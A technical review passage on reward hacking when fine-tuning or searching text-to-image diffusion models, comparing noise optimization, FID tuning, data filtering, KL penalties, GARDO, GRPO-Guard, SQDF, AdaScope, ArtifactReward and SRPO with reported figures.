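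They also tried searches that stay closer to their starting point. One starts from a single random noise sample, tests a few neighbors, moves to the best and repeats. This kept more diversity on ImageNet, though the benefit shrank when the neighborhood was too wide. On the FLUX prompts, these local searches generally scored slightly lower than best-of-N on both the target metric and Gemini's grades.

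Ma and colleagues suggest that scoring the whole set of images would be better. As a proof of concept, they built a set of 50,000 images by repeatedly adding whichever batch gave the lowest running FID. This lowered FID substantially, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already shown through resampling that selection can lower FID without visibly improving the images.

Multimodal language models are a common choice of scorer in later searches, according to *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own scorer reads the generator's internal features instead of the finished picture, and at an equal, very small budget it improved GenEval results by 2.7 percent over a standard multimodal scorer. A stronger search finds more of a scorer's errors, though a better scorer may have fewer to exploit. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion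 Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that images found by search could act as adversarial examples against the scorers, and suggests using them to train more robust ones.

### When selection becomes a gradient attack

A program can also improve the starting noise directly. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, did this with generators that make an image in one step:

1. The generator turns random noise into an image.
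2. HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP score the image.
3. Backpropagation traces the scores' gradient through the frozen generator to the noise.
4. The program changes the noise to raise the combined score and repeats, for 50 steps in all. It keeps the highest-scoring image along the way.

For noise $\varepsilon$, prompt $p$ and generator $G$, each update is

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\varepsilon\Big[K(\varepsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\varepsilon, p), p\big)\Big], \qquad K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\ln\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

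where $\eta$ is the step size, $R_i$ are the scores, $\lambda_i$ their weights and $d$ the number of values in the noise. The bound for best-of-N no longer applies, because the program can reach noise that random sampling would almost never produce. The term $K$ limits this by keeping the noise at a typical length. For 16,384 values, that length is 128. But a flat pattern in which every value equals 1 also has length 128, so $K$ can't ensure that the noise still looks random. The limit of 50 steps and a cap on the size of the gradient help too.

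Optimizing for CLIP alone raised the CLIP score more than optimizing all four scores did, but the images matched the colors in their prompts less well. In a test on 150 prompts with the generator SD-Turbo, optimizing CLIP alone raised the average CLIP similarity from 0.362 to 0.483 and the share of correct colors, as judged by a BLIP-based model, from 60.4 to 70.1 percent. Optimizing all four scores raised CLIP similarity only to 0.437 but raised the share of correct colors to 82.1 percent. In a larger test, optimizing CLIP alone lowered the aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48.

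With all four scores, the gains were at least partly real. Crowd workers preferred the optimized SD-Turbo images to the originals in 77 percent of comparisons. Diversity also increased, as the average DINO similarity between images for the same prompt fell from 0.770 to 0.712. But one-step generators start with unusually little variety, and artifacts can also make images less alike.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, tried a more flexible attack on a single score, optimizing the noise that the sampler adds at every step as well as the starting noise. They found that images could earn high rewards after leaving the distribution the generator had learned, and added a penalty for improbable noise to prevent this.

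In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) still found failures with that penalty in place. When the prompt was for a fly and the reward was the aesthetic score, the method made an attractive picture with no fly. With darkness as the reward, it made almost completely black images and left out a requested white cat. Zhai and colleagues prove that two noises can be close together and still produce very different images, so limiting changes to the noise doesn't necessarily limit changes to the picture. They also report that people preferred the paper's more restrained method in 80 percent of comparisons, even though its average reward was lower.

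### Tuning settings to FID

Developers usually try many settings for a generator and publish the version with the lowest FID. Two important settings are the strength of classifier-free guidance and the length of weight averaging. Weights fluctuate during training, so developers generate images with a running average of recent weights. A longer average is smoother but includes older weights.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, found a way to reconstruct weight averages of different lengths after training, so comparing them took little compute. They tested EDM2-S, a diffusion model for 512-by-512-pixel ImageNet images, using both FID and FD on DINOv2 features. The averaging length is a percentage of total training time, and a guidance strength of 1 means no guidance.

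| Setting | Best by FID | Best by FD, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging length, no guidance | 13% | 19% |
| Averaging length, guidance of 1.4 | 2% | 14% |
| Guidance strength | 1.4 | 1.9 |

At a guidance strength of 1.4, the averaging length that scored best on either metric scored very poorly on the other. After a quick look at the images, Karras and colleagues thought that choosing by DINOv2 distance gave pictures that were more coherent overall. They didn't ask viewers to compare the settings, but DINOv2 distances had tracked human judgments better in Stein and colleagues' study, so viewers would probably tend to prefer the DINOv2 choice.

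The measured benefit of guidance also depends on the metric. For the largest EDM2 model, the best guided version improved FID by 5 percent, from 1.91 to 1.81, and the DINOv2 distance by 23 percent, from 42.84 to 33.09. A developer who looked only at FID might decide that guidance was hardly worth the extra computation.

Later papers report similar conflicts on EDM2 models. In *Guiding a diffusion model using sliding windows* (2024), the DINOv2 distance improved but FID did not. In *Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025), a new guidance method lowered both distances by 40 percent on a model without class labels, which had a poor initial FID of 14.94. On a stronger model that used class labels, changing the guidance strength improved one distance but worsened the other. The two metrics thus tend to agree when a generator has large errors and disagree near the optimum, where developers do their final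 tuning.

Choosing checkpoints by FID can come close to training on it. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a larger EDM2 model in 28 rounds, measuring FID about 24 times per round and starting the next round from the best checkpoint. FID therefore influenced the final weights even though it wasn't in the loss. Adding a little guidance then lowered FID from 1.26 to 1.21. Nothing suggests that the gains were mostly illusory, but after guiding checkpoint selection through hundreds of measurements, FID was no longer a held-out metric.

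Tuning to the DINOv2 distance instead would probably give better settings, but developers would then need another held-out metric, or human viewers, to check the result.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering training images by aesthetic score applies the same kind of selection before the generator is trained. Keeping the top 10 percent of a collection can make any kind of image at most ten times as common, and the KL divergence from the original collection is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, less than for best-of-64. But the filter can completely remove kinds of images that score below the cutoff, and the generator may then never learn to make them. With best-of-N, a user can see the generator's full range again by turning the selection off.

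A filter can make one kind of picture much rarer without removing all of it. Suppose that kind makes up 10 percent of a collection and passes the filter 20 percent of the time, while everything else passes 40 percent of the time. Its share of the filtered data drops to about 5 percent.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the LAION predictor's effect on the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset, the collection of about 1.2 billion images used to train early Stable Diffusion. Filtering with the predictor disproportionately kept images whose captions mentioned women and removed those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

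This doesn't prove that the predictor responds to gender itself. Photographs captioned with different groups may also differ in lighting, pose or sharpness. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audited several aesthetic and preference scorers and found that simple tests with synthetic images misjudged both the direction and the size of their biases. It recommends testing scorers by changing one attribute within the same real photograph. The cause matters for repairing the predictor, but the generator learns from the skewed collection either way.

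It is less certain how strongly the skew carries over into generated images. The audit measured which images the filter kept, and later training stages or a specific prompt could offset some of the effect. A direct test would be to train the same generator once on filtered data and once on an equally large random sample, then compare the range of people, subjects and styles in the images each version produces.

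## How well does restraining the optimizer work?

Developers can reduce reward hacking without changing the reward by limiting how much training changes the generator. In most experiments, restrained generators kept more of their image quality and variety than unrestrained ones. The simplest restraints often make the reward rise more slowly, but newer methods avoid much of this slowdown by restraining only some images, updates or denoising steps. Even a restrained generator can still drift toward images that score higher than they should.

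### Stopping early and scaling back

Early stopping is the easiest restraint to apply. Reward hacking usually gets worse as training continues, so a developer can save the generator at regular intervals and keep a version from before the images deteriorated. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for drawing requested words correctly. Around the middle of training, image quality began falling quickly, and the lettering took up more and more of each picture until the rest of the scene collapsed. Stopping earlier would have preserved the scene but given up any later gains in spelling.

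The right moment to stop training is also hard to predict. With HPSv2 as the reward, images began to collapse around step 160 for FLUX.1-dev and about step 1,200 for Janus-Pro. The reward keeps rising during the collapse, so the developer has to look at the images or watch another metric, which then can't serve as a held-out metric in the final evaluation.

A developer can also finish training and then undo part of it. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the changes from fine-tuning, the scaled generator uses

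$$W = W_0 + s\,\Delta W$$

where $s = 1$ gives the fully tuned generator and $s = 0$ the original. DRaFT keeps its changes in separate LoRA weights, so trying a different $s$ requires no retraining. A developer can also blend two generators trained on different rewards by adding a scaled copy of each one's changes.

Scaling back helps most if the damage grows faster than the benefit. For example, if the benefit is proportional to the scale $s$ and the damage to $s^2$, halving $s$ keeps half the benefit but only a quarter of the damage. If both are proportional to $s$, halving it halves both. The best evidence for blending from human ratings is a study by Jena and colleagues, in which viewers gave higher ratings for quality and diversity when the original generator handled the early denoising steps.

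### What the KL penalty gains and costs

A KL penalty applies the restraint during training. For a prompt $c$ and finished image $x_0$, the generator maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x_0, c) - \beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\big)\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the generator in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives two reasons for it. The penalty discourages reward hacking, and it reduces forgetting, the loss of abilities that the reward doesn't test.

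The penalty is easy to compute because each denoising step draws from a bell curve. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, derive a formula for the cost. With their noise level, the cost of one step of length $\Delta t$ simplifies to

$$\frac{(1-t)\,\Delta t}{2t}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{a}\right)^2 \|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

where $a$ is the overall noise strength, and $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the directions that the two generators predict. For a given disagreement between them, the cost is proportional to $(1-t)/t$. This equals 1/9 at $t = 0.9$, when the image is mostly noise, and 9 at $t = 0.1$, when it is nearly finished. If the steps are equally long, the same disagreement therefore costs 81 times as much near the end. The penalty constrains fine detail much more tightly than layout.

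Liu and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63 to 95 percent on GenEval and from 59 to 92 percent on text accuracy. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, its scores from the aesthetic predictor, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward barely fell. Training with the KL penalty could match the reward reached without it while preserving image quality, but it took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping.

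*GARDO* reports a similar comparison with the same generator, using text accuracy as the reward and training for 600 steps with and without a penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but the HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 8.32. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.01$, accuracy reached only 0.86, while HPSv3 rose slightly to 9.89. The average distance between images for the same prompt fell from 21.8 to 19.4 without the penalty and to 21.3 with it.

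Longer training can make up for the slower learning under a penalty, but image quality may decline again. GARDO also tested DiffusionNFT, a different fine-tuning algorithm. Without a penalty, DiffusionNFT reached a GenEval score of 0.94 in 400 steps, and HPSv3 dropped to 5.66. With $\beta = 0.04$, GenEval was 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200. Between those steps, HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04, which was still far better than without the penalty. The aesthetic score, which was 5.07 before fine-tuning, fell from 4.87 to 4.55. The penalty did little for diversity, which ended at 13.7, compared with 11.8 without it.

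The penalty doesn't always slow training. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applies GRPO to generators that build images from discrete codes. The GenEval score reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps both with and without a penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, and most of the other scores were better with the penalty. Differences in the generator, the reward scale or the algorithm could explain why the same $\beta$ slows training so much more in one experiment than in another.

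### Can a weak original hold training back?

*GARDO* argues that a uniform penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. The penalty pulls every image toward what the original generator would produce, even though that generator is usually worse than the one the developer wants. The penalty grows as training moves the generator further from the original, and it can outweigh the reward. Abilities that the original lacks are hardest to learn, because the optimum under the penalty depends on how probable each image was under the original.

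To test this, the GARDO team trained generators to draw one to nine objects and then asked for 10 or 11.

| Training | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects | Accuracy, 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

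The strong penalty clearly held back a useful skill. The weak one slowed learning on the object counts used in training but made almost no difference for 10 and 11 objects. These results support the objection to strong penalties better than the claim that any uniform penalty blocks exploration.

GARDO's first change is to penalize only images with a doubtful reward. For each image, the program calculates the share of other images that it beats on the reward, $w_R$, and on two other scores, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

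$$u = w_R - \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{\text{aesthetic}} + w_{\text{ImageReward}})$$

If an image beats 95 percent of the others on the reward but only 20 and 30 percent on the other two scores, $u$ is 0.70. If it instead beats 90 percent on each of those two scores, $u$ is 0.05. Training starts by penalizing the 10 percent of images with the highest $u$ and adjusts that share as the scores disagree more or less.

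The second change replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after at most 100 updates. This lets the generator keep improving, but after each replacement it can move the same distance again without a larger penalty. The method therefore limits how fast the generator drifts more than how far it drifts in total.

The third change rewards variety. The program multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to the most similar image in its group, measured using features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. An image with an advantage of 1.2 and a distance of 0.3 gets 0.36, while a near copy with the same advantage and a distance of 0.05 gets 0.06. Negative advantages stay the same, so an image can't get a positive advantage just by being different from the others.

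This table shows the scores after 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. None of these versions divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, except possibly GARDO, whose description is unclear about this.

| Generator | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
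| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety reward | 0.95 | 22.10 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as GRPO without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, though its HPSv3 score was lower than the original model's. The ordinary penalty protected HPSv3 better but led to a much lower GenEval score. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval in 400 steps and raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57. The diversity reward evidently works better with some algorithms than with others.

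### Repairing the limit on each update

Like DDPO, GRPO uses clipping to keep each round of updates small. For each denoising step, the program divides the step's probability under the current generator by its probability when the image was made. A step stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds $1 + \epsilon$ for a high-scoring image or falls below $1 - \epsilon$ for a low-scoring one.

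Clipping doesn't measure the distance from the original, so many small updates can still take the generator far from it. Clipping also has no effect if the program makes only one update per set of images. As *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains, the current and old generators are then identical, so every ratio is 1.

Wang and colleagues found that clipping is lopsided in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. If an update shifts a step's mean by $\Delta\mu$, the logarithm of the ratio is

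$$\log r = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

where $z$ is the random noise in that step. The second term is positive as often as it is negative, but the first is never positive. If the mean of a single value moves by half a standard deviation of the noise, the first term is −0.125, and a typical ratio is 0.88 instead of 1. Real updates are far smaller, but so is the allowed range, which is only 0.01 percent in either direction.

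In Flow-GRPO's training, no ratio exceeded the upper limit at any step. Clipping therefore never restrained the push toward high-scoring images, and it restrained the push away from low-scoring ones almost exclusively at the last step.

GRPO-Guard adds the first term back and multiplies the result by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, which leaves $-\Delta\mu \cdot z$. The corrected ratios are centered near 1 and vary by similar amounts across steps, so one clipping range works at every step. In Flow-GRPO, gradients at some steps were about 20 times as large as at others. GRPO-Guard reduced this to about 2.5 times, which balances the steps' influence on training.

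To detect hacking, Wang and colleagues scaled HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward so that the original generator scores 1 on each, then averaged the three into a "gold" score. The table compares each method with and without their correction, after the same number of training steps and with no KL penalty.

| Generator and method | Reward | Reward value, before → after correction | Gold score, before → after correction |
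|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-GRPO | Text accuracy | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text accuracy | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

The correction barely lowered the reward and improved the gold score every time. But with GenEval as the reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 still scored 11 percent below the original generator. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even when clipping works, it can't eliminate hacking caused by the reward model's errors.

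People also compared 100 pairs of images from GRPO-Guard and the uncorrected methods on the GenEval and text tasks. They clearly preferred GRPO-Guard for image quality and overall, according to the supplement to *GRPO-Guard* (CVPR 2026). This is good evidence that the correction prevents visible damage. But the uncorrected generators were badly damaged, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer the corrected generator to the original.

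The supplement also compares the correction with a KL penalty of 0.04 on the text task. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, while GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher gold score. GRPO-Guard also did better than Flow-GRPO when both used the penalty, so developers can combine the two restraints.

### A KL penalty for gradient-based training

SQDF, the method that Kang and colleagues developed, combines a KL penalty with the reward's gradient. It relies on a soft Q-function, which estimates how promising a half-finished image is:

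$$Q(x_{t-1}) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\middle|\,x_{t-1}\right]$$

The average covers the pictures the original generator could make from $x_{t-1}$. If half of them would score 6 and half would score 7, the soft Q-value is 6.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 6.93 with $\beta = 0.1$. The smaller $\beta$ gives a higher value because a weaker penalty lets the generator shift further toward the pictures that score 7.

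Computing this exactly would mean finishing each image many times. SQDF instead scores the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0$, that its second network, a consistency model, predicts in one step. It then minimizes

$$-\gamma^{t-1}\,r(\hat{x}_0) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps left and $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, the reward would count only 13 percent as much with 41 steps left as with one step left. The penalty doesn't shrink in the same way, so it has relatively more influence early on. This probably helps the generator keep its original range of layouts.

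Kang and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty alone could explain SQDF's results by adding one to DDPO and DRaFT and varying its strength. SQDF generally reached higher rewards while keeping better prompt alignment and diversity. With HPSv2 as the reward, SQDF also did best when they compared methods at equal reward. The penalty alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and its effect depends on how the method estimates and uses the gradient.

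SQDF doesn't remove the trade-off between reward and diversity. Without the consistency model, the aesthetic score dropped from 7.87 to 7.10, but DreamSim diversity rose from 0.58 to 0.62. Without the store of earlier images that SQDF reuses in training, the aesthetic score rose to 8.06 and diversity fell to 0.56.

### Training on fewer denoising steps

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, restrain training by leaving out some denoising steps. They argue that a finished image's score provides little information about the earliest steps, when the picture is still mostly noise. In the last steps, the picture barely changes, and further training tends to exploit small details that raise the reward.

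Their method, AdaScope, chooses the steps separately for each prompt:

1. At each step, the program predicts the finished picture from the half-finished one.
2. It computes the prediction's CLIP score and starts training once the change in that score from step to step has leveled off.
3. It also computes the prediction's reward and stops training on later steps once the change in reward has leveled off.

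On average, training covered steps 5 to 32. A fixed range with the same endpoints did worse, which suggests that the best range depends on the prompt.

The main experiment compares methods at equal reward, which makes it easier to distinguish hacking from slow training. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and simple animal prompts, DDPO took 13.2 hours to reach a PickScore of 22, and adding AdaScope cut this to 5.4 hours. At that PickScore, the version with AdaScope had a higher ImageReward (1.03 vs. 0.99) and higher LPIPS diversity (0.679 vs. 0.624). With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, adding AdaScope cut the time to reach a score of 7 from 12.3 hours to 5.2, and diversity was again higher.

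AdaScope improved quality less consistently than it saved time. It made all four methods in the experiment faster and their images more diverse with both rewards. But adding it to D3PO, one of the four, lowered ImageReward from 0.89 to 0.76 when the aesthetic predictor was the reward. Yan and colleagues also had people and ChatGPT rate images on five qualities, including structure, detail and match to the prompt, and report that AdaScope did best.

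The generator uses the same weights at every denoising step, as in DRaFT, so training on some steps also changes its behavior at the steps left out. AdaScope therefore controls which steps supply the training signal more than how far the generator drifts from its original behavior.

### Judging one learned score with another

Most of the evidence that these restraints work comes from other learned scores. This evidence is weaker when the reward is itself a preference model, because related models such as PickScore and HPSv2 can easily overrate the same images. A preference model is less likely to share the errors of an object detector or a text reader, so the evidence is stronger when the reward is a GenEval or text-accuracy check.

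Some of GARDO's checks also overlap with its training. GARDO uses the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to choose which images to penalize, so they aren't fully held out, even though the generator doesn't directly maximize them. The diversity measure and the variety reward both use DINOv3 features. PickScore, HPSv3 and the CLIP score are more independent checks, but the evaluation doesn't include a human comparison.

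Even several scores together can miss an obvious failure. When Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore with ordinary Flow-GRPO, the model produced nearly identical faces from different starting noise and figures with distorted proportions. Its gold score still rose to 1.16, which suggests better images than the original model's.

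## How well does changing the reward work?

Restraining the optimizer leaves the reward's errors in place. To correct them, developers can change the reward itself by combining several scores, adding a check for a known defect, scoring images relative to something else, or retraining the reward model as the generator changes. In several studies, people preferred the resulting images to those from ordinary fine-tuning. But each remedy corrects only some errors, and most of the evidence comes from the remedies' designers.

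### Combining several scores

The simplest approach is to average several scores. Suppose each of $K$ scores equals true quality plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

Averaging four scores with unrelated errors halves the error. If the correlation is 0.8, it removes only about 8 percent.

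Scores built on CLIP, such as HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, are likely to have correlated errors. If CLIP gives a normal hand and a six-fingered hand nearly the same embedding, the aesthetic predictor gives them nearly the same score. Fine-tuning on preference data could help HPSv2 and PickScore distinguish the two, but only if the data contains enough examples of the difference.

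Their biases aren't identical, though. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that HPSv2 favors reddish tones and PickScore purple ones, while ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, favors overexposed areas. Averaging the rewards can partly cancel these biases.

In their study of preference mode collapse, Chen and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 and the CLIP score together.

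| Method and reward | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.581 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |

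Adding CLIP reduced most of the damage, even though HPSv2.1 is a version of CLIP. This may be partly because HPSv2.1 had less influence on training. But with Flow-GRPO, the gain in HPSv2.1 shrank by about 40 percent and the loss in GenEval by about 80 percent, so adding CLIP did more than weaken the optimization. Both generators still had less variety of style, layout and tone than the original.

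Hong and colleagues got a similar partial benefit from combining HPSv2 with an object detector. On the larger Janus-Pro generator, the two rewards together raised the overall WISE score from 0.469 to 0.516, while the detector alone left it unchanged and HPSv2 alone lowered it. But the images were still oversaturated, and structural defects were no less common. A mixture of four rewards, which added two models that score the image's content, also reached 0.516.

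### Setting a target for each prompt

PG-OT, the method in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, combines four rewards (CLIP, HPS, and the ICT and HP models by Ba and colleagues) without fixed weights.

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and the program scores them with all four models.
2. The program keeps the images on the Pareto frontier. An image is on the frontier if no other image scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one.
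3. During training, the program matches new images to points on the frontier and adjusts the generator to reduce the squared distance between their scores.
4. At regular intervals, GPT-4o looks for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Once only the more reliable rewards remain, the targets also include the best new images made during training.

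For example, with two rewards, images scoring (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) are both on the frontier, but one scoring (0.5, 0.5) isn't, because the (0.6, 0.6) image scores higher on both rewards.

With the squared distance, the push toward higher scores weakens as the score approaches the target. If the target is $t$ and the current score is $r$, the slope of $(t-r)^2$ is proportional to $t-r$, so it is zero at the target. An ordinary reward keeps pushing the score up after the generator has no real improvements left to make.

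Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT to the original generator in 76 percent of comparisons, to training on a weighted sum of the same four rewards in 80 percent, and to training on HP alone in 61 percent. Since HP comes from earlier work by the same lead researcher, these votes don't show how well the method would work with other rewards.

Dropping bad rewards seems to have mattered at least as much as combining them. With only the precomputed targets, 7 percent of images scored higher than the original generator's on all four metrics. Adding the GPT-4o check raised that share to 15 percent, and the full method reached 17 percent.

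One of the paper's main results is doubtful. It reports that 48 percent of PG-OT's images beat the original on both ICT and HP, compared with 36 percent after training on HP alone. But the HP-trained generator reportedly won 52 percent of comparisons on ICT and 90 percent on HP. Unless the two measures treat ties differently, at least 43 percent of its images must have won on both, and PG-OT's lead would be about 5 points at most instead of 12.

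### Adding a check for deformed images

Combining existing scores won't help with a defect that none of them detects reliably. Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

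A program improved the question using about 200 labeled images, without retraining the model. It collected images that the model had misjudged, had a language model suggest why the question had failed, generated reworded versions, and kept those that best predicted the labels. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

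ArtifactReward picked the clean image in 80 percent of the 202 test pairs, compared with 68 percent for ImageReward, the best of the existing scores. For the bird above a pair of scissors, where HPSv2 had scored the deformed image higher, ArtifactReward gave the clean image 0.84 and the deformed one 0.48. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so the program may have tuned the question on some of the same images, and ArtifactReward's accuracy on new images could be lower.

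The table shows WISE scores for training with and without ArtifactReward.

| Generator and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
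| Janus-Pro-7B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPSv2 and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, all three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

Realism improved in every case. Aesthetics scores fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color, but stayed above the original generator's. For the larger generator, ArtifactReward turned the overall loss from HPSv2 into a gain. It didn't make images match their prompts better than the original generator's did; that required the detector.

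ArtifactReward reversed less of the decline on the second benchmark, which also uses models as judges. The larger generator's total score fell from 0.981 to 0.956 after training on HPSv2 and recovered only to 0.973 with ArtifactReward. Hong and colleagues report no human comparison. GPT-4o, which grades realism in WISE, may overlook some of the same defects as the vision-language model behind ArtifactReward.

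### Rewards based on comparisons

A relative reward uses the difference between two judgments instead of a single score. Pref-GRPO, for example, rewards each image by the share of comparisons it wins within its group. The judge's biases still decide each comparison, so a judge that always prefers the glossier image will still reward gloss. The average share in a group is always one half (unless there are ties), so the training reward can't show whether the images are getting better or worse overall.

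Shen and colleagues instead compare two scores for the same image. Their method, SRPO, adds a phrase for a desired quality to the prompt, then a phrase for an unwanted one, and subtracts the second score from the first. For a CLIP-type reward, this gives

$$r(x) = f(x)\cdot(C_1 - C_2)$$

where $f(x)$ is the image's embedding, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the embeddings of the two prompts. Suppose a natural-looking portrait scores 0.31 as a "realistic photo" and 0.27 as a "CG render", while a glossy one scores 0.34 and 0.33. The ordinary reward favors the glossy portrait, but the relative reward favors the natural one, by 0.04 to 0.01. Any bonus that an image gets with both phrases cancels out.

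SRPO also changes how the gradient reaches the generator. It adds known noise to a finished image, lets the generator remove a small part of the noise, and subtracts the rest exactly. This recovers a clear picture even from a very noisy one, so the reward can guide early denoising steps. Shen and colleagues call this part Direct-Align and also tested it alone, with the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward. Ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts. The table shows the percentage of each generator's images that they rated "excellent".

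| Generator | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

The methods that raised the HPSv2.1 score got lower ratings than the original model, while SRPO left the score unchanged and got far higher ratings. Since Direct-Align alone didn't help, the relative reward probably accounts for most of the improvement. Training with SRPO took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

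However, the reward favored realism, which was one of the qualities people rated. Besides bias, the subtraction may also cancel much of the reward for fulfilling the user's request, because both prompts contain that request. Shen and colleagues saw only a small drop in GenEval, from 0.678 to 0.665. When Chen and colleagues tested SRPO as a competitor to their own method, GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.623 and ImageReward from 1.67 to 1.53. In their examples, SRPO fails to draw well-known characters such as Iron Man.

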